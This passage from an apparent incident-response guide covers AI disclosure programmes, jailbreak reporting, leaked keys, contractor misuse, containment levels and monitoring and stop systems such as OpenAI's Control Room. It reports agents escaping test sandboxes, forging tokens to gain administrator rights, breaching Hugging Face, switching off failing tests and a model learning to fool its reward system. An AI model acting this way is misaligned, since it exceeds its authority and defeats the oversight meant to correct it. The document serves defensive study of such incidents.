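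The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account and reported it to them. Banning a user without referring the case to the police stops the company from helping that user, but it does nothing else to protect the people around them, and it may leave nobody able to see the danger.

OpenAI has since relaxed its rule and will consider a referral even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rule. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

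According to the letter, OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before 26 February, possibly before the attack. If the new rule was in force before the attack, reviewing recent bans could have turned up this account in time. A company that lowers its threshold should review the cases it narrowly decided not to refer.

The objection to a lower threshold is that it would expose many harmless people to the police. O'Leary's letter describes referrals as a balance between users' privacy and public safety. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and if a looser rule flagged one in 100,000 of 300 million people, it would produce 3,000 referrals. Almost none of those people would have gone on to kill anyone. Some would get a visit from armed officers because of a short story or a private moment of despair. Other users might stop telling a chatbot about violent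 thoughts, and could then miss a chance to be steered towards help. In some countries, the police might use the information against a dissident.

It is also easy to judge the reviewers too harshly in hindsight. Judging whether their decision was reasonable would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that year whose owners never hurt anybody. Still, the disagreement among a dozen people about several days of violent scenarios was a sign that the case needed outside expertise.

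In its *Abuse Investigator* job posting, OpenAI now asks for at least 12 years' experience with violent offenders or similar threats. It would be safer to let that investigator and an on-call lawyer make urgent referrals to the police themselves, and to require leaders who overrule them to record their reasons. The referral can include only the relevant messages and whatever identifies the person, while the company withholds the rest of the account's history until the police obtain a warrant.

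## Receiving and routing reports from outside researchers

Developers learn about some security problems only because an outsider tells them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may have included the companies' own staff, and many of the incidents may have been ordinary faults, so the figure doesn't measure how much security researchers contribute, but it does suggest that automated alerts miss many incidents.

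Outsiders also seem to be better than developers at finding jailbreaks. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), one of Anthropic's goals is for its own testers to outperform all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The post interprets the company's August 2026 Risk Report to mean that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

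### The path of a report

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who saw a stranger's conversations after changing one digit in a web address, wants to tell the company. She might look for a security.txt file, a standard web page with the address for such reports, or the company's page on a platform that runs disclosure programmes for many companies, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Her report may include some of the stranger's messages as proof, so only a few people should be able to open it.

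The company should acknowledge the report within a day or two and tell the researcher when she will hear more. If she hears nothing, she can't tell whether the company is working on the problem or has lost her email, and she may decide to publish.

Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the flaw. This one is easy to check with two test accounts because it either works every time or not at all. Jailbreaks are harder to check because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works in 1 of 20 attempts on average, an engineer who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing only failures (0.95 to the fifth power). An attacker who automates 60 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The engineer should record the success rate over many attempts, along with the model's version and settings, and shouldn't close the report after a few failures.

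The severity level depends on how much harm the flaw could do, how easily someone could use it and whether anyone already has. The person who sorts reports then sends this one to the engineers who own the website, and asks the detection and response team to search the logs for other people who changed the digit. Companies can easily forget to ask for the log search, because the incident seems finished once the flaw is fixed.

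The fix for the website is to check that the person requesting a conversation owns it. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024. Under this plan, a report from the bounty programme or an alert from a classifier starts a rapid response, in which engineers retrain the classifiers and test them against the new method. If they can't do that immediately, they change the model's standing instructions to reinforce its limits. Human reviewers handle unclear cases.

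After acting on a report, the company should tell the researcher what it changed and invite her to try again, since she may know a variation that still works. If it rejects a report, it should give a reason she can challenge.

Researchers usually wait to publish until the company has fixed the flaw or an agreed deadline has passed, often 90 days. This works less well for jailbreaks, which a company may never fully fix. A reasonable compromise is for the researcher to describe the method in general terms and withhold the exact wording, while the company passes the full version to other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

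### The study of 264 vendors

Many AI companies offer researchers no way to start this process. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities, drawn from nine lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 documents, some only a contact address with a few lines of text.

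They divided each document into elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they also sorted 422 passages by theme and used archived pages to trace how the rules had changed since 2018. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One study found no public reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36% of its sample. Another 40% paid bounties, 16% ran a disclosure programme without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% of the companies explicitly addressed AI security. Among companies that provide models, 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. At the largest developers, it is therefore harder to determine which reports the company will accept than to find a channel.

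Flaws that also exist in ordinary software were the most widely accepted. The table shows how many times the policies included or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
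| Hallucination (confident but false answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies excluded flaws for several reasons. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The argument about the user's session is fair when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but much weaker when someone gets help with a weapon, which could harm other people.

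Only 33 bounty programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty of them used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included safe harbours, compared with 18% of the others. That may be because companies with more developed programmes are more likely both to mention AI and to offer safe harbours.

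The study covers written policies, which can differ from what companies do. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the rules of private programmes, and they may have missed some channels that a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed too.

### Rules at five developers

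The rules change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, so a researcher should read the current version before testing anything.

OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bounty to $100,000 in March 2025, but that programme doesn't pay for getting a model to misbehave. The company argued that problems with a model are not separate flaws that engineers can fix directly, and it directed researchers to an unpaid channel. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which covers attacks such as hidden instructions that take over another user's agent. An attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which rules out the one-in-20 method above. The programme also excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI pays for some in private campaigns, including $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many forbidden questions)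 against its biology safeguards.

Anthropic is more welcoming to jailbreak reports. Its policy invites reports about the safety of its models, and in May 2025 it announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. It pays for universal jailbreaks because they could help someone through all the steps of making a weapon, whereas a trick that gets one bad answer is much less useful.

Google started a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000 before bonuses. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which Google asks users to report inside the product. Microsoft offers up to $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistants and has a separate severity scale for AI. It generally excludes attacks that affect only the attacker. xAI takes reports through HackerOne, an arrangement that was tested when a key leaked in 2025.

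Confidentiality rules can be strict. OpenAI asks researchers in its security programme to keep a flaw secret until it allows publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. Its private biology campaigns require a nondisclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but the agreement may stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

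OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all publish safe harbours. These usually apply only to research that follows the programme's rules, so someone who tests a type of flaw the rules exclude may not be protected. A safe harbour also binds only the company that publishes it, so if a researcher reaches a customer's data through a flaw in an AI product, the customer may still be able to sue.

### The case for wider rules

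*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three changes. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow shared rules of good conduct. Developers would run programmes with a much broader scope, including safety problems as well as security flaws, and would legally protect people who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might affect.

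The last proposal addresses a problem that a single company's programme can't solve. Many applications run on someone else's model, so a flaw found in one application may be the model developer's responsibility and affect hundreds of other products. The same jailbreak may also work on models from several developers. At present, a researcher has to work out which companies are affected and report to each under different rules. Piao and colleagues recommend, more modestly, that application companies should either forward such reports or tell researchers whose model they use.

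Developers have practical reasons for keeping their programmes narrow. A bounty for every harmful answer would attract a huge number of reports, most of them minor or duplicates, and leave staff less time for the flaws that expose customers' data. Bounties are also hard to set for problems that engineers can't tell whether they have fixed. Under a broad safe harbour, criminals caught asking for malicious software could claim to be testing the safeguards. A central store of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves.

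These are better arguments against paying for all reports than against accepting them. A company can offer money for a short list of serious flaws and still read reports about everything else. It could group the unpaid reports by method and investigate any method that starts appearing often. Piao and colleagues suggest something similar for harmful content. Such content made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they studied, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as flaws. The coordination centre will probably take longer to set up, because rivals would have to agree on who runs it and who can read the reports.

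### The xAI key

An xAI employee published a working API key in code on GitHub in 2025. The security journalist Brian Krebs described the case that May in *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs*. GitGuardian, which scans public code for leaked secrets, found the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of Grok. Some appeared to be for work with data from SpaceX and Tesla, Elon Musk's other companies.

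GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to submit the report through HackerOne, and the code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

The first alert probably failed because it went only to the person who made the mistake. He may not have seen it or understood what the key could do. Asking GitGuardian to fill in a form was also a poor response to a report about a live key. A company can create the case record itself later, but someone should revoke a working key as soon as they confirm what it is.

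Deleting the code doesn't disable the key, because anyone who has copied the key can keep using it. So the detection and response team has to revoke the key, check that it no longer works and look for other secrets in the same code. If a product depends on the key, engineers may need to issue a replacement first, but that should take minutes or hours.

The abuse team then has to find out who used the key. It can compare the requests with the employee's normal work and look for unfamiliar network addresses, unusually large numbers of requests or attempts to copy a model's answers. Some of the unfamiliar requests may come from GitGuardian, which reported the leak and had to learn which models the key could reach. Asking whoever reports a leak for the times and network addresses of their tests can save investigators days of work.

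The insider risk team separately investigates how a company key got into public code. The most likely explanation is carelessness, and investigators should start from there. They would check whether the employee had permission to hold the key, whether he had published other keys, and what he did after the alert in March. If the company punishes an honest mistake harshly, the next employee who gets such an alert may delete the file and tell nobody.

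### Where each report should go

The table is a suggested extension of the earlier division of work to outside reports. At smaller companies, one person will do several of these jobs.

| What the outsider reports | Who leads | Who else is needed | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website shows other people's conversations | Detection and response | Website engineers, legal | Block the access and save the logs |
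| A working key or password is public | Detection and response | Abuse team, insider risk team | Revoke it |
| A jailbreak | Safeguards engineers | Abuse team | Measure how often it works and look for accounts using it |
| Hidden instructions can take over a customer's agent | Detection and response | Safeguards and product engineers | Restrict the tool the attack uses |
| An employee or contractor is misusing access | Insider risk team | Detection and response, legal | Limit who sees the tip, and stop any access that could do serious harm |
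| A customer is using the model to hurt people | Abuse team | Legal | Check whether anyone is in immediate danger |
| A model is acting beyond its authority | Detection and response, with a safety or alignment lead | The researchers running the model | Stop the model and save its records |
| The flaw is in another company's software | Detection and response | Engineers who use the software | Pass the report on and protect the company's own copy |

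A report that needs several teams should have one owner, who gives each team its task and replies to the researcher. Otherwise several people may ask the researcher the same questions, or each may assume that another has replied. The owner doesn't have to know everything the teams find. In the xAI case, whoever wrote to GitGuardian wouldn't have needed to know about the employee's record.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

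In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover misconduct by a few contractors at companies that label training data. Anthropic disclosed the case in its August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which ran without its biological classifiers.

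The contractors' route to the models was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. That was fast, but Anthropic's own monitoring had not stopped the contractors before then, so the response depended on someone sending a tip and someone else reading it promptly.

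Anthropic said nobody took model weights or reached customer data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the Risk Report, adds that the access ran through the vendor's environment, not the system that serves paying customers. A vendor's platform is harder to monitor because another company may own its logs and staff records. The contract should therefore let the developer get those records within hours.

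Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons and worries more about distillation. An investigator could start looking for dangerous biology by reading a few conversations, but to detect distillation would start with the number of requests and whether they systematically covered many subjects.

This one tip concerned a software flaw, a stolen key, possible abuse and misconduct by insiders. A bounty programme's form might have been a poor fit for it, since these forms usually have fields for the affected product and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Someone who knows only that colleagues are using a model they shouldn't have access to can't supply either. A company needs a simple way to take reports about people as well as software. It should also keep the sender's name from the vendor, because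 the sender may work there and California's SB 53 doesn't protect contractors.

### When a test looks like abuse

A researcher who tests safeguards does many of the same things as an abuser. She asks for dangerous material, rewords the request after each refusal and may automate hundreds of attempts. If she uses several accounts to check that a jailbreak works reliably, software that links related accounts may flag them as an organised group.

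Telling the model that she is a researcher doesn't help an outside researcher much, since the GTG-1002 hackers made a similar claim. The enforcement system may also have no connection to the disclosure programme, so it can ban her while another team is reading her report. She may then lose access to the conversations she needs as evidence.

A company can also ban someone for work it dislikes. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen in the winter of 2023–24 after he showed that its image generator could produce near copies of film frames. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company in such a case is enforcing its rules or punishing a critic.

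*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) separates a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits, from a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. A promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost her account. The paper also criticises policies that let the company alone decide whether someone acted in good faith. Under such a policy, the company can withdraw its promise when a finding is embarrassing.

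To avoid banning researchers for testing its models, a developer could let them register the account, type of test and dates in advance. The enforcement system would check this register before banning an account and send any match to a human reviewer. Developers can arrange this access individually with outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which already work with Anthropic. Independent researchers need a simpler process because they may find a flaw by accident and have no time to register. The developer could let them appeal to someone who can see both the ban and the disclosure reports, and it could keep the account's records until that person decides.

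Registration should prevent an automatic ban but leave blocking and logging on. Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked both for eleven months. If a test requires weaker safeguards, the researcher should use a separate account with narrow permissions and an end date. Some honest people will find registration too slow or won't want to give their names, and they will still risk a ban.

### Reporting flaws in other companies' software

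AI developers also have to report the flaws they find in other companies' products. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its agents attacked the company's own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and distributes software packages.

OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after its responders discovered the administrator-level compromise. The agents had sent the program a forged access token with an invalid signature, and the program had returned a valid one with administrator rights. OpenAI later reported other flaws, helped JFrog reproduce them and checked that the patches worked. In a 28 July update on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said its models had found some of these other flaws during the company's own review.

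JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes the reports as immediate. That is fair counting from 5 July, but the agents had used a different Artifactory flaw to reach the internet by 26 May. If the OpenAI team that noticed this access at the time had traced it to Artifactory, JFrog could have heard about the problem nearly six weeks earlier.

After the first report, OpenAI blocked the paths in Artifactory that it knew were vulnerable and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within days, agents were using other unknown flaws in the same program to get out, which led to the Hugging Face intrusion. When attackers have found one serious flaw in a program, the company should assume there are more and isolate the program while it looks for them.

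JFrog released a fix for all its customers. It could protect its cloud customers directly, but it had to tell customers who run their own copies to upgrade. JFrog's release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI, each with a number in the public CVE catalogue, as Willison (2026) noted. JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but it doesn't identify that event. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first successfully exploited an Artifactory flaw weeks before the first report.

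A developer in this position should tell the vendor that the flaw has already been exploited, even if the developer's own model did it. This is embarrassing, but a vendor may treat a flaw very differently once it knows that an attack works outside a laboratory. The developer should also remove other people's passwords from the evidence and withhold technical details from the public until customers have had time to upgrade. Customers who run their own copies remain exposed until they upgrade, so the vendor may need to give them a temporary defence, such as blocking certain requests, before a patch is ready.

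Models can now find flaws faster than many vendors can fix them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's joint effort to secure critical software, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. A large vendor may cope with its share, but a volunteer maintaining a small program could receive more reports in a week than they can read. AI developers that send reports on this scale should first reproduce each flaw, then remove duplicates, list the most dangerous ones first and include a proposed patch.

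## Escalating an alert and containing the incident

An alert may come from a classifier, a log search, a colleague or a stranger's email, and the first person to read it often can't tell which team should handle the case. A company therefore needs one procedure that works for every kind of alert. Suppose the AI agent from the earlier example uses an administrator's password to switch off a failing test during an internal training run, and a monitor flags the login at 2 a.m.

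### From the alert to containment that holds

The engineer on call starts by saving the agent's full transcript, the model version and the logs of every system the password opens. For serious incidents, the Coalition for Secure AI also wants copies of the model weights and of any database the model searched, with a record of who has handled each item. Copying all of that takes time, so if the agent is still doing damage, the engineer should cut its network connection and freeze the machine without erasing it. This stops most of the harm and keeps most of the evidence. OpenAI did much the same on 5 July 2026, when it took a compromised server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

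An AI tool can help the engineer read a transcript that runs to thousands of steps. But the transcript may contain text that the tool's model would mistake for instructions, and the coalition warns that attackers can target these tools too. She should therefore run the tool in an isolated environment.

Her notes should separate what she saw, such as "The agent logged in as an administrator at 1:52," from what she thinks it means, such as "The agent was only trying to fix the test." If a guess like that goes into the record first, everyone who joins later may treat it as settled.

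She then assigns a severity level based on the worst plausible outcome, because at 2:10 nobody knows what else the agent has done with the password. She should consider how far the problem could spread, whether it could affect people outside the company, and whether the damage is reversible. Someone can lower the level later if they give a written reason.

One person now becomes the incident lead, who gives the orders, keeps track of who is doing what, and leaves the technical work to others. When security and alignment staff share a case, as they would here, one of them still has to make the final decisions. The security engineer should probably do this for the first few hours, with a written handover if the investigation turns to the model's training. In the coalition's sample table of duties, the lawyers are accountable for statements to outsiders, which leaves the lead free to run the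 response.

The lead calls an alignment specialist, the researchers who own the training run and whoever manages the system the agent entered. They stop the run and change the password. They also look for anything the agent left behind, such as new accounts, which would still work after the password change. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts of their own within 22 minutes of getting an administrator's token.

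Then the team checks that the containment works. The old password should fail, and the same behaviour should not turn up in other runs. But repeating the original attack tests only the original route. After OpenAI rebuilt its compromised server on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent got through less than 47 hours after the server came back. The coalition recommends penetration tests and red-team exercises as well as attempts to reproduce the attack, so that someone looks for new ways out before the company relies on the repair.

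### Four severity levels

The table below is illustrative. A company would have to adjust the times to its staffing and the examples to its products.

| Level | Example | Response begins | Who may order containment | Who may approve a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A customer uses a known jailbreak to get a crude joke | Within two working days | Analyst on duty | The same analyst |
| Moderate | A contractor has copied internal documents, but no weights or customer data, to a personal drive | Within four hours | Head of the insider risk team, with a lawyer's advice | The same head |
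| High | An agent uses a password nobody gave it, inside the company's network | Within 15 minutes, at any hour | Incident lead on call | Heads of security and safety together |
| Critical | Someone is copying weights out of the network, or an agent has entered another company's systems | Immediately, with automatic blocking where possible | Anyone on call, until the incident lead takes over | A senior executive, after a written safety review |

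More people are allowed to stop work during a critical incident than during a moderate one, but fewer are allowed to approve restarting it. A few minutes' delay in a critical incident can do permanent damage, whereas there is usually time to call a lawyer when someone has copied documents. This wider authority means someone could stop important work for a poor reason, or even as sabotage, so the incident lead should review every stop in a critical incident within the hour.

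The level should also rise when separate cases turn out to be connected. If three contractors copy documents in the same week, it might be a coincidence, but they might also be working for the same buyer.

### Choosing how to contain an incident

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued that developers should prepare ways to restrict a model after release, because earlier testing will miss some dangers. Their framework, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes five kinds of restriction. A developer can limit who uses a model, how often they use it, what they may use it for or what the model can do, or it can shut the model down. It can also combine these, for example by keeping a model available to emergency services while cutting off everyone else.

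The table compares the restrictions most relevant to AI developers with measures that security teams already use against insiders and intruders.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a person's access | Further use of their logins, badge and agents | The person can't work, and a guilty one knows about the investigation | Yes, within minutes, though an innocent employee may not forget it |
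| Rotating keys | Anyone who holds the old key | Outages in products that still rely on it | No, but it can issue new keys |
| Banning accounts | Abuse from those accounts, until the user opens another | Honest customers lose service when the company is wrong | Yes, but not the work they missed |
| Restricting a feature, such as web access | One route to harm, for every user | All customers lose the feature | Yes, easily |
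| Withdrawing a model | All use through the company's service | Customers' products may break | Yes, but some customers may have left |
| Halting evaluations or training | Further actions by models in those runs | Idle computers and delayed research | Yes, usually from a saved checkpoint |
| Locking down weights | New copies and new downloads | Researchers can't work, and updates to the service may wait | Yes, but copies already taken stay out |

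Responders should normally choose the narrowest measure that they are confident covers the threat. If they don't yet know how far the threat extends, they should start with a broad measure and relax it as they learn more. O'Brien and colleagues also list decommissioning, in which the company destroys the model and its data. Responders should not do this in the first hours because it would also destroy evidence.

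Some harm can't be contained. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a customer has used a model to design a pathogen and has already circulated the design. Disabling the account can't undo that, but tighter access to the model can still stop someone else from producing another design.

A model becomes harder to withdraw as more customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could have built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with critical customers in advance, such as an older model or human operators. They also suggest exceptions in service contracts, so that the company isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

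The 2023 framework applies only to models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls, because nobody can recall published weights. It also focuses on models already in use, but the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, and developers have since had to apply similar restrictions to their own research. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI then resumed some smaller runs but kept the largest planned one on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

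In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its reward system, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. It disclosed this in August. Going back to a checkpoint removes what the model has learned since, which a pause can't do. But it only works if someone notices the behaviour soon enough and can tell when it began.

### OpenAI's rules after August 2026

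OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its models' reasoning and actions during training and evaluations. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page on-call staff at any hour. These staff may end the experiment, and if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the relevant activity".

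Responders usually need a reason to stop a run, as they did on 27 June, but under the new rule they need a reason to let it continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the rule as an outright stop, but OpenAI's own wording leaves room for someone to decide otherwise. If the notification and the investigation each take their full 30 minutes, an agent could act for an hour before anyone pauses it. OpenAI's agents created their administrator accounts in less than half that time.

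The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it has covered all use involving tools since OpenAI concluded on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. It hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing the monitoring covers.

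OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what the agents had done. A replay also can't show whether the people who received the alert would have stopped the run.

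OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation and what should follow at each severity level. These behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. During training, OpenAI may contain the problem immediately, correct it while the run continues, or correct it before the next run. OpenAI's August technical report lists the decisions that need a clear owner, including pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving restoration, but does not give the owners' job titles.

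A September incident exposed that gap. When a model in training reached the internet, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as expected. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection had worked well, but staff missed the deadline set by the 30-minute rule by roughly two hours. People who expect software to stop a run may not realise that they now have to decide whether to stop it themselves.

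In November OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a central stop system for its research that it says will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing output. When someone stops the job, its later requests fail, whatever the researcher's own code does. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions to avoid making a fresh check every time.

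If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests. That is safer than letting models run unsupervised, but every outage will stop legitimate work and tempt researchers to bypass the system. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The Insider also reports that the monitor can trigger a stop on its own, which should help when the people on call hesitate.

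CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitor decides to intervene. In September that decision took far longer than 35 seconds. The research process can also keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the agent has already started might therefore keep copying files, so responders still need to cut the network connection. OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system.

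### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's classifier for test environments blocks an escape attempt before alerting anyone, so a slow reply from the person on call does less harm. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, modified so that training doesn't reward the model for evading it. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic expects them to run a monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model exceeds its permitted scope.

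The classifier looks only for aggressive probing of a test environment, attempts to escape it and unexpected internet access. Other misbehavior by a model might be discovered only in a later review of its transcripts. Anthropic's August post includes no severity scale or time limit for investigating an alert, and doesn't specify who may keep a run going or restart one. The company may have internal rules on these points.

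Automatic blocking suits clear violations that happen too fast for people to intervene, and O'Brien and colleagues recommended it for those cases. OpenAI's deadline is more useful for ambiguous behaviour that a classifier could easily misjudge, such as agents leaving one another notes. A developer needs both, and OpenAI seems to be moving that way, as it is working on infrastructure to end evaluations when the people it pages don't reply quickly.

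### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert implies a 5% chance that a training run will cause 200 units of harm if it continues. Pausing the run would prevent the harm but lose 4 units to idle computers and delay. The expected harm from continuing is 5% of 200, or 10 units, which is more than the 4 units lost by pausing, so the company should pause even though the run would probably be fine.

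| Chance of harm | Expected harm from continuing | Cost of pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 4 | Continue |
| 2% | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | Pause |
| 20% | 40 | 4 | Pause |

The break-even probability is the harm the pause causes divided by the harm it prevents, here 4 divided by 200, or 2%. If a pause would prevent only half the harm, because the agent has already leaked some passwords, the break-even probability doubles to 4%.

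A shorter pause is justified at a much lower chance of harm. If the 4 units cover a two-day pause, a half-hour pause comes to about 0.04 units, assuming the cost rises evenly with time. The half-hour pause is then worthwhile if the chance of harm during it exceeds about 1 in 4,800. This supports stopping a run before investigating, whereas OpenAI's rule lets the run continue while staff investigate. The cost won't always rise evenly, because some jobs lose hours of work whenever they stop. Engineers could reduce that loss by saving checkpoints more often.

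The calculation already includes false alarms. If only one in 200 alerts of a certain type comes before real harm, the probability is 0.5% and a two-day pause isn't worth it. The company should then improve the monitor or use a less disruptive measure, such as cutting off the run's internet access. The estimate of how severe the harm would be is less certain than the probability. People can justify or reject a pause by assuming a large or small enough disaster, so the company should agree on rough values for common types of harm before an incident.

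People on call will tend to underestimate the probability that an alert is real. Most of the alerts they have seen were false, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many come to expect the next one to be false. An innocent-looking explanation can also end an investigation too early. The responders on 27 June correctly traced the suspicious scanning to a cybersecurity test, but that didn't make the scanning safe. At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, and the company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

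A pause also immediately annoys colleagues whom the engineer knows, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and may fall on strangers at another company. Experience then discourages pausing, even when it is the better policy. If 20 alerts each carry a 5% chance of harm, pausing every time loses 80 units and never pausing loses 200 on average. But about 19 of the 20 pauses will prove unnecessary, and even the useful one may look unnecessary because the harm never happens.

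A default pause helps because the engineer doesn't have to argue for it at 2 a.m. Managers should avoid criticising people for reasonable pauses that proved unnecessary, and should have someone recheck a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. The person waiting for the results should not judge the alert. OpenAI has described a monitor for long sessions that pauses the model and lets the user resume if the alarm seems false. This is quick and probably fine for minor alerts, but the user often has the strongest reason to carry on.

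### Restarting

When the pause begins, the incident lead should write down the conditions for restarting, before the cost of delay can influence them. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restarting a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. The bar would include extensive tests, ideally involving outsiders, and some models may never meet it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Control Room already requires an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents. It would be useful to know how often OpenAI rejects one.

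Who approves a restart matters as much as the paperwork. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on releasing a model, subject to the board committee's oversight. The same arrangement could work for restarts after critical incidents, when there is time for a review. Leaders have commercial reasons to restart quickly, so they should record why they reject any advice to wait.

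A company can also restart in stages, beginning with the work that could do the least harm. After pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments closed until someone could review them by hand, and others until it had a better classifier. According to The Insider, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, with the models cut off from the internet. Both companies resumed part of their research before they had solved the whole problem. Staff should watch the first runs more closely than usual and keep the authority to stop them again without new approvals.

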